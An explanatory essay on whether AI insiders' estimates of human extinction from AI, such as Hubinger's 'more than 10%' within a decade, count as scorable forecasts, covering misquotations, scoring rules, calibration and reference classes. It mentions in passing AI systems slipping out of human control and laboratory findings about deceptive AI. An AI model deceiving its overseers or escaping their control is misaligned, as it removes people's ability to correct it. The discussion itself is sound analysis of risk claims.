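# Are AI insiders' warnings of human extinction reliable forecasts?

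## What have AI insiders said about extinction?

Some people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models believe that the technology could kill every human being, and several have estimated the probability. An insider is a current or former employee or executive of a company that makes such models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Insiders have voiced this fear for years, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and a senior colleague who was staying agreed with him.

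### The exchange of September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. On 8 September he announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and, in the thread's most widely shared sentence, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Hindustan Times reprinted much of the thread in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

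Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps on the posts in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

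He then posted a clarification, which far fewer headlines picked up. He wrote that the risk from present models is "low", as Anthropic had already said in its latest risk report. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. "Right now there's no risk of extinction", he told Anderson Cooper, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both men were talking about systems that nobody has built yet, so finding today's chatbots harmless is not a reason to disagree with them.

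The number is Hubinger's own estimate. Financial Express pointed out in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10% probability to human extinction, and International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* that the company declined to comment on the posts. In an assessment published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as low, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Later in September, Reuters reported that the company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" ahead of its stock market listing. A company can include such a warning in a prospectus without having any view on how likely the risks are.

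### What "doom" covers

Insiders usually call such a number their p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defined the term as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and noted that people disagree about what that includes. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their society to machines.

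Human extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but many existential catastrophes would leave people alive. A person's probability of existential catastrophe therefore can't be lower than their probability of extinction, and it may be several times higher. Someone could consistently put "doom" at 25% and extinction at 3%. Two insiders who both say 20% may be making different claims, since one may mean extinction and the other any existential catastrophe.

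Coxon described different events in the days after he resigned. In his thread he wrote about everyone dying by the end of the decade. He then told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", and told WIRED that a failure of alignment could bring "a catastrophic outcome in the next few years". Someone who combines the three statements could conclude that he expects extinction in 2027, which he never said.

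### Statements that differ in kind

Coxon's famous sentence is a claim about what the people building AI believe. It is true if they do believe it, even if they are all mistaken. He gives no probability of his own in that sentence.

Other insiders backed the report. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems that may outperform them), wrote that developers think the technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", he added. NDTV (2026) reproduced a post by Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, saying that "many researchers" there and elsewhere believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Anna Wang, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, called the sentiment common among her peers.

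Testimony from three companies makes it hard to doubt that the belief is widespread, but it doesn't establish how widespread, because "many" and "common" are not counts. Coxon also wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which fits badly with a claim about "the people building AI" in general. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied to Hubinger that he did not know what his probabilities on literal extinction were, though he thought humanity would need luck to avoid the various ways AI could go badly.

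Of the statements insiders made that week, Hubinger's comes closest to one that a later observer could check, though it may not qualify as a forecast. He named an event (the death of all humans), a period (the next decade, so until about September 2036) and a probability. But he gave only a lower bound, "more than 10%", which fits both someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60%.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave a similar bound in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research. He put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". The Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, mentions no deadline. It is unclear from the story whether Nanda meant the chance of extinction by a particular date, such as 2036, or at any time in the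 future, which would be a very different belief.

Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, put his warning as a conditional. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he wrote, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". Axios quoted the post in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. To turn this into a plain probability of mass death, one has to multiply three quantities:

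P(superintelligence without robust alignment) × P(permanent loss of control, given that) × P(most people die, given both)

Christiano uses "I expect" for the middle quantity, which suggests that he puts it above one half. He uses "could" for the last one, which leaves its probability open, and he says nothing in the post about the first. Someone who thinks governments will stop the race in time could agree with the whole post and still consider the overall risk small. The worst case in the post is the death of most people, which falls short of extinction.

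In November 2026 Christiano gave some of the missing numbers on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quoted him as saying that the risk of AI systems slipping out of human control over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. Christiano also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year on the current trajectory, if nobody slows down. These are among the most specific figures that any insider has offered, and people will be able to compare part of them with events within a year. But losing control of AI systems is not the same as everyone dying. The one-in-three figure also assumes that development does not slow, whereas the 10% figure seems to allow for the chance that it does,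 so dividing one by the other would not give Christiano's probability of losing control once superintelligence exists.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That description surely covers extinction, but perhaps also a dictatorship that rests on AI or an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Because the outcome is vague and Amodei gave no date, it is hard to say what would show him right or wrong. Axios's guide to p(doom) gave his estimate as 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome".

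Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. The day after Coxon's thread, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate. He has also told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Readers could take this as a reason to ignore his estimate, or as a fair description of an estimate he still thinks is worth giving. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta before he founded AMI Labs, also calls every such estimate a wild guess, and his own guess is that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

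The best-known earlier warning contained no estimate. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it sincerely, which probably helps explain why so many people did. Hubinger, by contrast, gave a number and a time period, and did so as a current employee responsible for working on the problem.

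### What the retellings lost

Within days, journalists had combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's estimate. The Irish Times reported a "more than 10 per cent" chance that all humans would be dead by the 2030 World Cup, and attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower" researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger, who gave the estimate, was not a whistleblower and had said nothing about 2030. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), published on a much smaller site, makes the same mistake in its headline, although its summary correctly attributes the figure to Hubinger and gives the period as the next decade.

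The phrase "within the decade" may have contributed to the error, because it can mean either within ten years or before the 2020s end. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses it for Hubinger's 10% estimate in the line under the headline, then opens the article with "within the next decade". Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, also used "within the decade", but attributed the claim to people in the AI industry generally and left the probability out of the summary.

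How much the swap matters depends on how Hubinger spreads his estimated risk over the ten years, which he has not said. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, or roughly 4.4% by the end of 2030. The misquoted figure of 10% by the end of 2030 would then be more than double what he claimed. If he expects superintelligence very soon, more of his estimated risk falls in the early years and the gap is smaller.

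Other changes were smaller. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the ten years but changed "more than 10%" to "10%", which turned a minimum into a point estimate. The summary of her article also adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's post. This makes his claim milder, because readers may assume the safeguards are coming, when Hubinger had just written that there was no plan for them. Some retellings also softened his clarification. One of the two International Business Times articles reported him as adding that current models "are not an extinction threat", but he had called the risk from them low.

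CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) follows Hubinger's wording closely, but the word "could" makes the headline ambiguous. Read literally, it gives a more than 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone. Most readers will have understood it as the chance that AI will actually do so, which is almost certainly what Hubinger meant. His post allows both readings, since the "it" in "I personally think it is >10%" refers to a sentence about what AI could do. The distinction matters somewhat, because a system might become able to kill everyone and never do it.

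The label "insider" can be applied just as loosely. Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* presents Nate Soares as a "former Google AI expert" who puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%. Soares was an engineer at Google but is now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned about superintelligence. He says he has not paid into his Google retirement account for about a decade. He technically meets the definition of an insider, but whatever he knows about the models of 2026, he did not learn it as a Google employee.

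## What makes a statement of belief a forecast?

Nate Soares has neglected his retirement account, which is good evidence that he means what he says about extinction but hardly any evidence that he is right. Sincerity depends on whether speakers believe what they say, while accuracy depends on how well their statements match the world. A weather presenter may sincerely announce a 70% chance of rain on many days, even though it rains on only three in ten of them. Another might read out accurate figures from the weather service while privately thinking them nonsense, so her forecasts would be accurate but insincere.

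Much of the argument in September 2026 was about sincerity. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported the suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI play up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. Anticipating this, Coxon had written in his thread that executives and senior researchers, if anything, tone down their fears for the press. Knowing whether public statements overstate or understate what insiders believe would not settle how likely extinction is. VandeHei and Allen had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded more and more frightened, and they still called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

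### "Could", "will" and "10%"

In everyday English, the same sentence can express several different beliefs. "I believe AI could kill everyone" is a claim about possibility, so a sincere speaker might put the chance at 0.1%, 99% or anything else above zero.

"I believe AI will kill everyone by 2030" commits the speaker to thinking extinction by then is more likely than not, and usually much more likely. The statement is also easy to refute, because it is false if people are still alive in 2031.

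Someone who says "My credence is 10%" is reporting how strongly they believe something, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person whose credence in human extinction from AI is 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely and, if forced to answer yes or no, would have to say that AI will not kill everyone. Listeners may still hear the statement as a cautious way of saying that it will.

People can also use a probability to express general worry or uncertainty rather than a precise estimate. Dario Amodei told CNN in September 2026 that he used to give flat probabilities because they were "an easy way to express" that things might go wrong, according to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*. Axios similarly wrote that, inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses a number this way is sincerely worried, but may have no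 settled view on whether 10% is a better figure than 5% or 20%.

### What a forecast needs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, noticed that many experts make predictions too vague to hold them to. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, illustrates this with an invented pundit who says that Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis". The claim sounds authoritative, but the pundit has not said how far the currency must fall or by when, and because he said "may", he cannot be proved wrong. Tetlock's remedy is to tie the prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford adds that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die.

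Spelled out in full, a forecast needs:

- a defined event, described well enough that people who disagree about its likelihood would agree on whether it had happened
- a deadline
- any conditions under which it applies, such as "if no government restricts the training of larger models"
- a probability, meaning one number for the event
- a way to resolve the question, such as a data source or a judge that everyone accepts beforehand

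How an event is defined can greatly change the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It cites a survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the full automation of labour only by 2116. The two events sound nearly the same to an outsider, yet the estimates are 69 years apart, and "doom" is much vaguer than either event. Even when the definition stays fixed, changing how a survey frames the question can shift the answers by ten to 15 years.

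Conditions matter because a single probability averages over futures that may carry very different risks. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance of catastrophe if companies coordinate and 18% if they race, and thinks the two futures equally likely. Their overall figure is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10. Someone else may also say 10% because they think the danger is the same whatever companies do. These two people would give a government very different advice, but nobody could distinguish their views from the overall figure alone. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts of advanced AI. They argue that a decision-maker who is given a 20% chance of an event learns little about whether a given action would change that chance.

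Amodei now prefers to give conditional estimates. He told CNN that the chance of something going wrong is very low if "we take the right paths", and could be higher than 10% if we take the wrong ones. Estimates like these are more useful for deciding what to do, but they also make it easier for the speaker to avoid being proved wrong. Observers can only score the estimate whose condition comes true, and if nobody has defined the right paths, the speaker can decide afterwards whether the world took them. Amodei gave no exact figure for either kind of path in that answer, and no probability that the industry will choose well.

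A foolish forecast can meet every requirement on the list, so a listener also needs a reason to trust the number, either a tested method or the speaker's track record on similar questions. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* offers John Graunt as an example of a tested method. In 1662 Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before they turned six. Anyone could repeat his calculations and check the estimate against the next year's records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists fed data on hospital admissions into models that they could test against actual deaths. Cosmos Institute argues that no comparable model turns laboratory findings about deceptive AI systems into a probability of extinction.

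### How to score a probability

One outcome can't show that "10%" was right or wrong, so people who score forecasts use a penalty that grows with the gap between the probability and what happened. Write p for the probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is

(p − o)²

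A forecaster who says 10% gets a Brier score of (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Lower is better. The logarithmic score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty, it is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the forecast probability of the event. A 10% forecast gets 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't.

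Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score by reporting their true credence. Suppose Ana's credence in some event is 10%. If she exaggerates and reports 30%, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13. If she is honest, she expects 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Understatement costs her something too:

| What Ana reports | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
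|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% (her true credence) | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.441 |

The same holds for any credence. If Ana's true credence is q and she reports p, her expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report doesn't affect the term q(1 − q), and the squared term is smallest when p = q. Her expected logarithmic penalty is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is zero only at p = q, where the penalty is again smallest.

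Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and o, Ana would expect a penalty of 0.18 for honestly reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero, so her best choice would be to report zero.

The two proper rules treat very small probabilities differently, which matters for a tail risk, the risk of a rare and extreme event. If Ana's credence is 1% and she reports 0.1%, her expected Brier penalty rises by less than 1%, while her expected logarithmic penalty rises by about a quarter. The Brier score therefore gives her little incentive to report 1% rather than 0.1%. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. The investor Marc Andreessen would get that penalty if doom occurred, since he puts his p(doom) at exactly 0%, according to Cosmos Institute.

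Scoring rules only encourage honesty in people who expect a score and care about it. Nobody had set one up for posts on X.

### Calibration

Scores become informative over many forecasts. Suppose Ana gives a 10% probability to each of 200 events, and 20 of them happen. Ben does the same for 200 other events, and 2 happen. Both may have been sincere. Ana is well calibrated because her stated probability matches the frequency. Ben overstated the risk tenfold, since only 1% of his events happened.

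Bad luck is a poor explanation for Ben's record. If each of his events had a 10% chance and they were independent, two or fewer would happen about once in five million attempts. But no single forecast shows that he is poorly calibrated, since each of the 198 times an event didn't happen, he had said it probably wouldn't. This is why Cosmos Institute calls calibration a property of a forecaster's overall policy. When a good forecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because roughly 17% of the many other things they gave that chance have happened.

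A forecaster's record has to include the failures. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early-20th-century forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. His forecasting didn't work especially well, but he advertised his successes heavily and his reputation grew.

It also has to cover comparable questions. Ben's average Brier penalty is 0.018 and Ana's is 0.09, so Ben looks five times better even though he is much worse calibrated. His events were rarer, and low penalties are easier to get on events that almost never happen. His penalty should instead be compared with what he could have scored on his own questions. If he had said 1% each time, it would have been about 0.01. On raw scores, a forecaster who overestimated the chances of many unlikely disasters could beat a careful one who worked on elections.

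Good forecasting takes more than calibration. Ana could have achieved her perfect calibration by learning that about a tenth of such events happen and saying "10%" every time, without looking at any of the cases. Cara looks at the same 200 events and gives 40% to 40 of them, of which 16 happen, and 2.5% to the other 160, of which 4 happen. She is as well calibrated as Ana, but her average Brier penalty is 0.0675 against Ana's 0.09, because she could tell the riskier cases from the safer ones.

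Listeners probably want this second skill most in warnings about AI. Suppose a researcher had given every frightening new technology of the past century a 10% chance of disaster, and a tenth of them had ended in disaster. The researcher would be perfectly calibrated but would have told us nothing about AI in particular.

### Four warnings against the list

The warnings of Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks come from the same evening in September 2026. Amodei gave his 25% figure a year earlier. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he was on stage when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he "really" hates. He also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, so taken literally they leave no room for outcomes in between. He was more likely using the numbers to express a mood than assigning a probability to every possible outcome.

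| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Conditions | Probability | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills "us all" | End of the decade | None stated | None, only "could" | No. A survey could test his claim about what AI builders believe |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About September 2036 | None stated | More than 10% | Not without a single number |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "The next few years" | None stated | None, only "could" | No. Event, date and probability are all open |
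| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated | 25% | Not without a definition and a date |

None of the four warnings qualifies as a forecast. Even Hubinger's doesn't, because he gave only a lower bound. If humanity is still here in September 2036, a credence of 11% would get a Brier penalty of about 0.01 and a credence of 60% would get 0.36. His lower bound is consistent with both, so it doesn't determine his penalty.

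His bound is still far more informative than "could". Listeners can infer from it that he rejects every figure from zero to 10%, and so disagrees with anyone who thinks the risk negligible. That information is easy to lose. Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives* reported that Hubinger believes the chance is "under 10%", which is consistent with a chance of one in a million. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but a few lines later made the familiar mistake of moving its deadline to 2030.

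Observers could score Amodei's 25% if he defined the event and set a date. Coxon used the word "could", so no outcome would let them score his sentence. For example, if everyone is alive in 2031, that will not make it any more or less true.

### Credences that nobody can score

Insiders could reasonably reply that they never claimed to be forecasting, and that a credence is the clearest way to report how uncertain they are about something important. People often have to make decisions about one-off events, and "10%" is less open to misunderstanding than "a serious risk".

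The reply is right about what a credence is. Even a credence that nobody can score has to fit with the speaker's other beliefs. Hubinger has said that his worry is about superintelligence. If superintelligence is the only way he expects AI to kill everyone, then his credence of more than 10% in extinction within a decade commits him to more than 10% for superintelligence in that decade. If he denied this, others could point out the contradiction without waiting until 2036. A speaker can also revise a credence in public. If Hubinger moved from "more than 10%" to "more than 30%" after some incident, his colleagues would learn how seriously he took it. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) accepts that such numbers help technical people compare and update their beliefs.

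Gold argues that when non-specialists hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate, when it comes from judgment and prior belief rather than data or a model. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold fairly describes how people hear the number, and he concludes that insiders should warn people without one. But they would then be left with "could", which tells the public less. It would be better to keep the number and explain how they reached it. Hubinger's only explanation in his post was the words "I personally think".

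A bare credence also doesn't show how much thought or evidence lies behind it. Somebody about to roll a fair ten-sided die has a credence of 10% that it will land on seven, and knows exactly why. An insider may say 10% about extinction because it feels too high to ignore and too low to count as a prediction. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight, whom Cosmos Institute cites, called it risk when people can calculate the odds and uncertainty when they understand the situation too poorly to do so. Amodei made a similar point to CNN when he complained that a 10% chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". Either kind of 10% forecast gets the same Brier score for the same outcome. But new evidence should hardly change the credence about the die, while it could justify a large change in the one about extinction. An insider may be more honest giving a bound or a range than a single number, even though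 that makes scoring harder.

Cosmos Institute goes further than Gold, arguing that a credence which doesn't need to match any feature of the world can't be wrong about the world, and so "tells you nothing about it". It asks what outcome would show that a p(doom) of 30% was mistaken. But no single outcome would show that a 30% chance of rain tomorrow was mistaken either. The weather service's forecasts can be tested because it makes thousands of them, as Cosmos Institute itself says when it discusses calibration.

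A statement about someone's state of mind can also be evidence about the world. If a mechanic looks at your brakes and says "I'm worried about these", she is describing her own feelings, but she has also given you a good reason not to drive. Her worry is evidence about your brakes because mechanics' worries tend to depend on the condition of the brakes, and because she has found out many times whether she was right. An insider's credence is evidence about the risk of extinction only if there is a similar link between what insiders believe and what is true. Sincerity can't establish that link. A record of past forecasts could, but Sarma and colleagues found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration even on the narrower question of when human-level AI will arrive.

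## Can a probability of extinction be checked?

Nobody has shown that insiders' estimates of extinction risk depend on how large the risk really is, and some critics think nobody could. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). When they republished the essay in October 2026, they added that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those they had criticised two years earlier.

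They ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without asking how they got the number. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to justify a probability in three ways:

- count how often similar events have happened in the past
- derive the probability from a model of how the event would come about
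- point to a good record on other questions and ask for trust

They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI. They object to the evidence for this particular number, and they accept that better evidence could in theory answer their objection. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unprecedented events, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts from whom the Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts about AI.

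### Past frequencies

An insurer estimates the chance that a driver will crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability for a new one. The insurer could use drivers in the same city, drivers of the same age or owners of the same car, and no choice is uniquely correct. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimates might differ by about 20%, which is good enough for selling insurance.

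Choosing which past events to use for comparison gets harder as the event being forecast becomes more unusual. No country had left the euro by 2015, so a forecaster judging whether Greece would leave had no direct precedent. Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says the forecaster could still have looked at failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

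To estimate the probability of extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The possible classes also lead to very different estimates. Someone who treats AI as one more technology will arrive at a tiny probability, since people have invented many thousands of technologies and none has killed everyone, but someone who treats it as the arrival of a more capable species will arrive at a large one.

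The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He thinks there is good reason to start with a low estimate, since most technologies are harmless, but that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. That seems right, but the forecaster then has to decide how far to raise the estimate, and counting past technologies doesn't show whether to multiply it by ten or ten thousand.

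Counting past human extinctions helps even less. The count is zero, but anyone alive to count would get zero even if our ancestors had been very lucky to survive.

Insiders still face the reference-class problem if they describe their estimate as a personal belief. Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the problem affects every interpretation of probability. Before assigning a probability to a one-off event, people have to decide what sort of event it is, and the probability they assign will depend on that decision.

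One reply is that forecasters often manage without a good reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of one "a matter of degree, not kind". *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), written while Hickman worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the risk of nuclear war as an example. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and there have been several close calls since. The nuclear policy expert James Acton compared forecasting their use today to predicting a modern American presidential election using only results from before the electoral reform of 1804, but he still thought the attempt worthwhile.

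Hickman also gives an example of a successful forecast. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's estimate was 34% on 15 December, when Foreign Policy published an article arguing that an attack was unlikely. It was 45% on 28 January and rose to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

One successful forecast, chosen afterwards, is weak evidence of skill, and invasions have happened many times before. Still, the examples of nuclear war and Ukraine show that an event can have a sensible probability without a clean reference class. But they don't provide a reference class for extinction, so someone who hears 10% from one insider and 0.1% from another has no frequency to compare them with.

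### What asteroids have that AI lacks

Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception among extinction risks, which is asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. They can extend that relationship to estimate the frequency of larger impacts that no one has observed. They use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and destroy global agriculture. The risk is the estimated frequency of impacts above that energy.

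For a known asteroid, astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact more directly. They first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and by late January its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's page *2024 YR4*. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, according to Newser's *You Can Stop Losing Sleep Over That Asteroid*. This asteroid was far too small to cause extinction, but the same method works for larger ones.

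Astronomers calculate the range of places where the asteroid could be on that day and how much of the range Earth takes up. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) explains that further observations shrink the range, and that the probability reaches zero once Earth lies outside it. As long as Earth is still inside the range, Earth takes up a larger share as the range shrinks, so the probability can rise before it falls. By late February, NASA had cut its estimate for an Earth impact to 0.004%. The estimated chance of a Moon impact rose from 0.8% to 1.7% and then 4.3%, until NASA ruled it out with the James Webb Space Telescope in early 2026.

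An astronomer who had exaggerated the risk would have had to change the estimate within weeks. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is not based on a comparable range of possible positions, so it is unclear which observation should change it to 5% or 20%.

Even with a large amount of data, estimating the probability of extinction requires a theory of how far a trend continues. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The researchers found that the probability of an attack falls in a clear pattern as the number of deaths increases. Extending this pattern to the entire human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years.

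titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude, meaning that the largest attacks in it were roughly a thousand times as deadly as the smallest, but the extrapolation covers seven more. If the trend bends slightly downwards, the true figure could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed considerably during the 50 years. With AI there are too few deaths to establish even this much of a trend, and any trend would describe present systems, which are not the ones that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon fear.

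titotal adds that even for asteroids, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect one. This matters little to the asteroid estimate, because the natural rate of impacts is useful on its own. But much of the risk from AI depends on what companies and governments do. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly contrast asteroids, a purely physical system, with AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and governance.

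Some researchers have tried to build models anyway. Several estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than those behind asteroid estimates, and point out that the models don't address loss of control.

Another approach is to split the path to extinction into stages and multiply their probabilities, as one would have to do with Paul Christiano's conditional warning. The result can be badly wrong if the stages are related. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall, but Trump won. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how much surviving one stage raised the odds of surviving the next.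 A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of six doubtful steps to extinction can make the same mistake and get a reassuringly low number.

### One decade is one case

Without a frequency or a model, one could still wait to see what happens. Suppose Dana is undecided between two views, that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 10% and that it is 0.1%. She gives each view a 50% chance of being right. If everyone is alive when the decade ends, Dana should update as follows:

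P(10% view, given survival) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

After ten years without extinction, her confidence in the 10% view has fallen from 50% to about 47%. The drop is small because survival was likely on both views, with a probability of 90% on the 10% view and 99.9% on the other. The likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.9 = 1.11, meaning that survival is 1.11 times as probable on the second view as on the first.

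Several cases would add up, because the ratios multiply. To favour the 0.1% view by 20 to 1, Dana would need

1.11ⁿ = 20, so n ≈ 29

That means 29 comparable and independent cases in which people developed AI for a decade without catastrophe, and there is only one. Dividing the decade into ten years doesn't give Dana more evidence, because on the 10% view the probability of surviving all ten is still 0.9.

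In practice, Dana may learn less than this. If nobody has built superintelligence by 2036, she will know that it took longer than some people expected, but almost nothing about how dangerous it is.

Extinction itself would be much stronger evidence. It is 100 times as probable on the 10% view as on the 0.1% view, so it should raise Dana's confidence in the 10% view to 99%, but she could not use this evidence because she would be dead.

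Scoring rules that normally reward honesty also fail for extinction. A probability of extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of zero receives the smallest penalty under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore say zero whatever they believed, and survivors who ranked old forecasts would always put the lowest one first.

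In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when the public judges forecasts only after a disaster. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who always predicted values far too high. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But among the largest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was only 1.16. If people check forecasts only after catastrophes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Extinction creates the opposite distortion, because people can check forecasts of it only when it hasn't happened, which favours whoever always predicts safety.

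### Forecasters F and G

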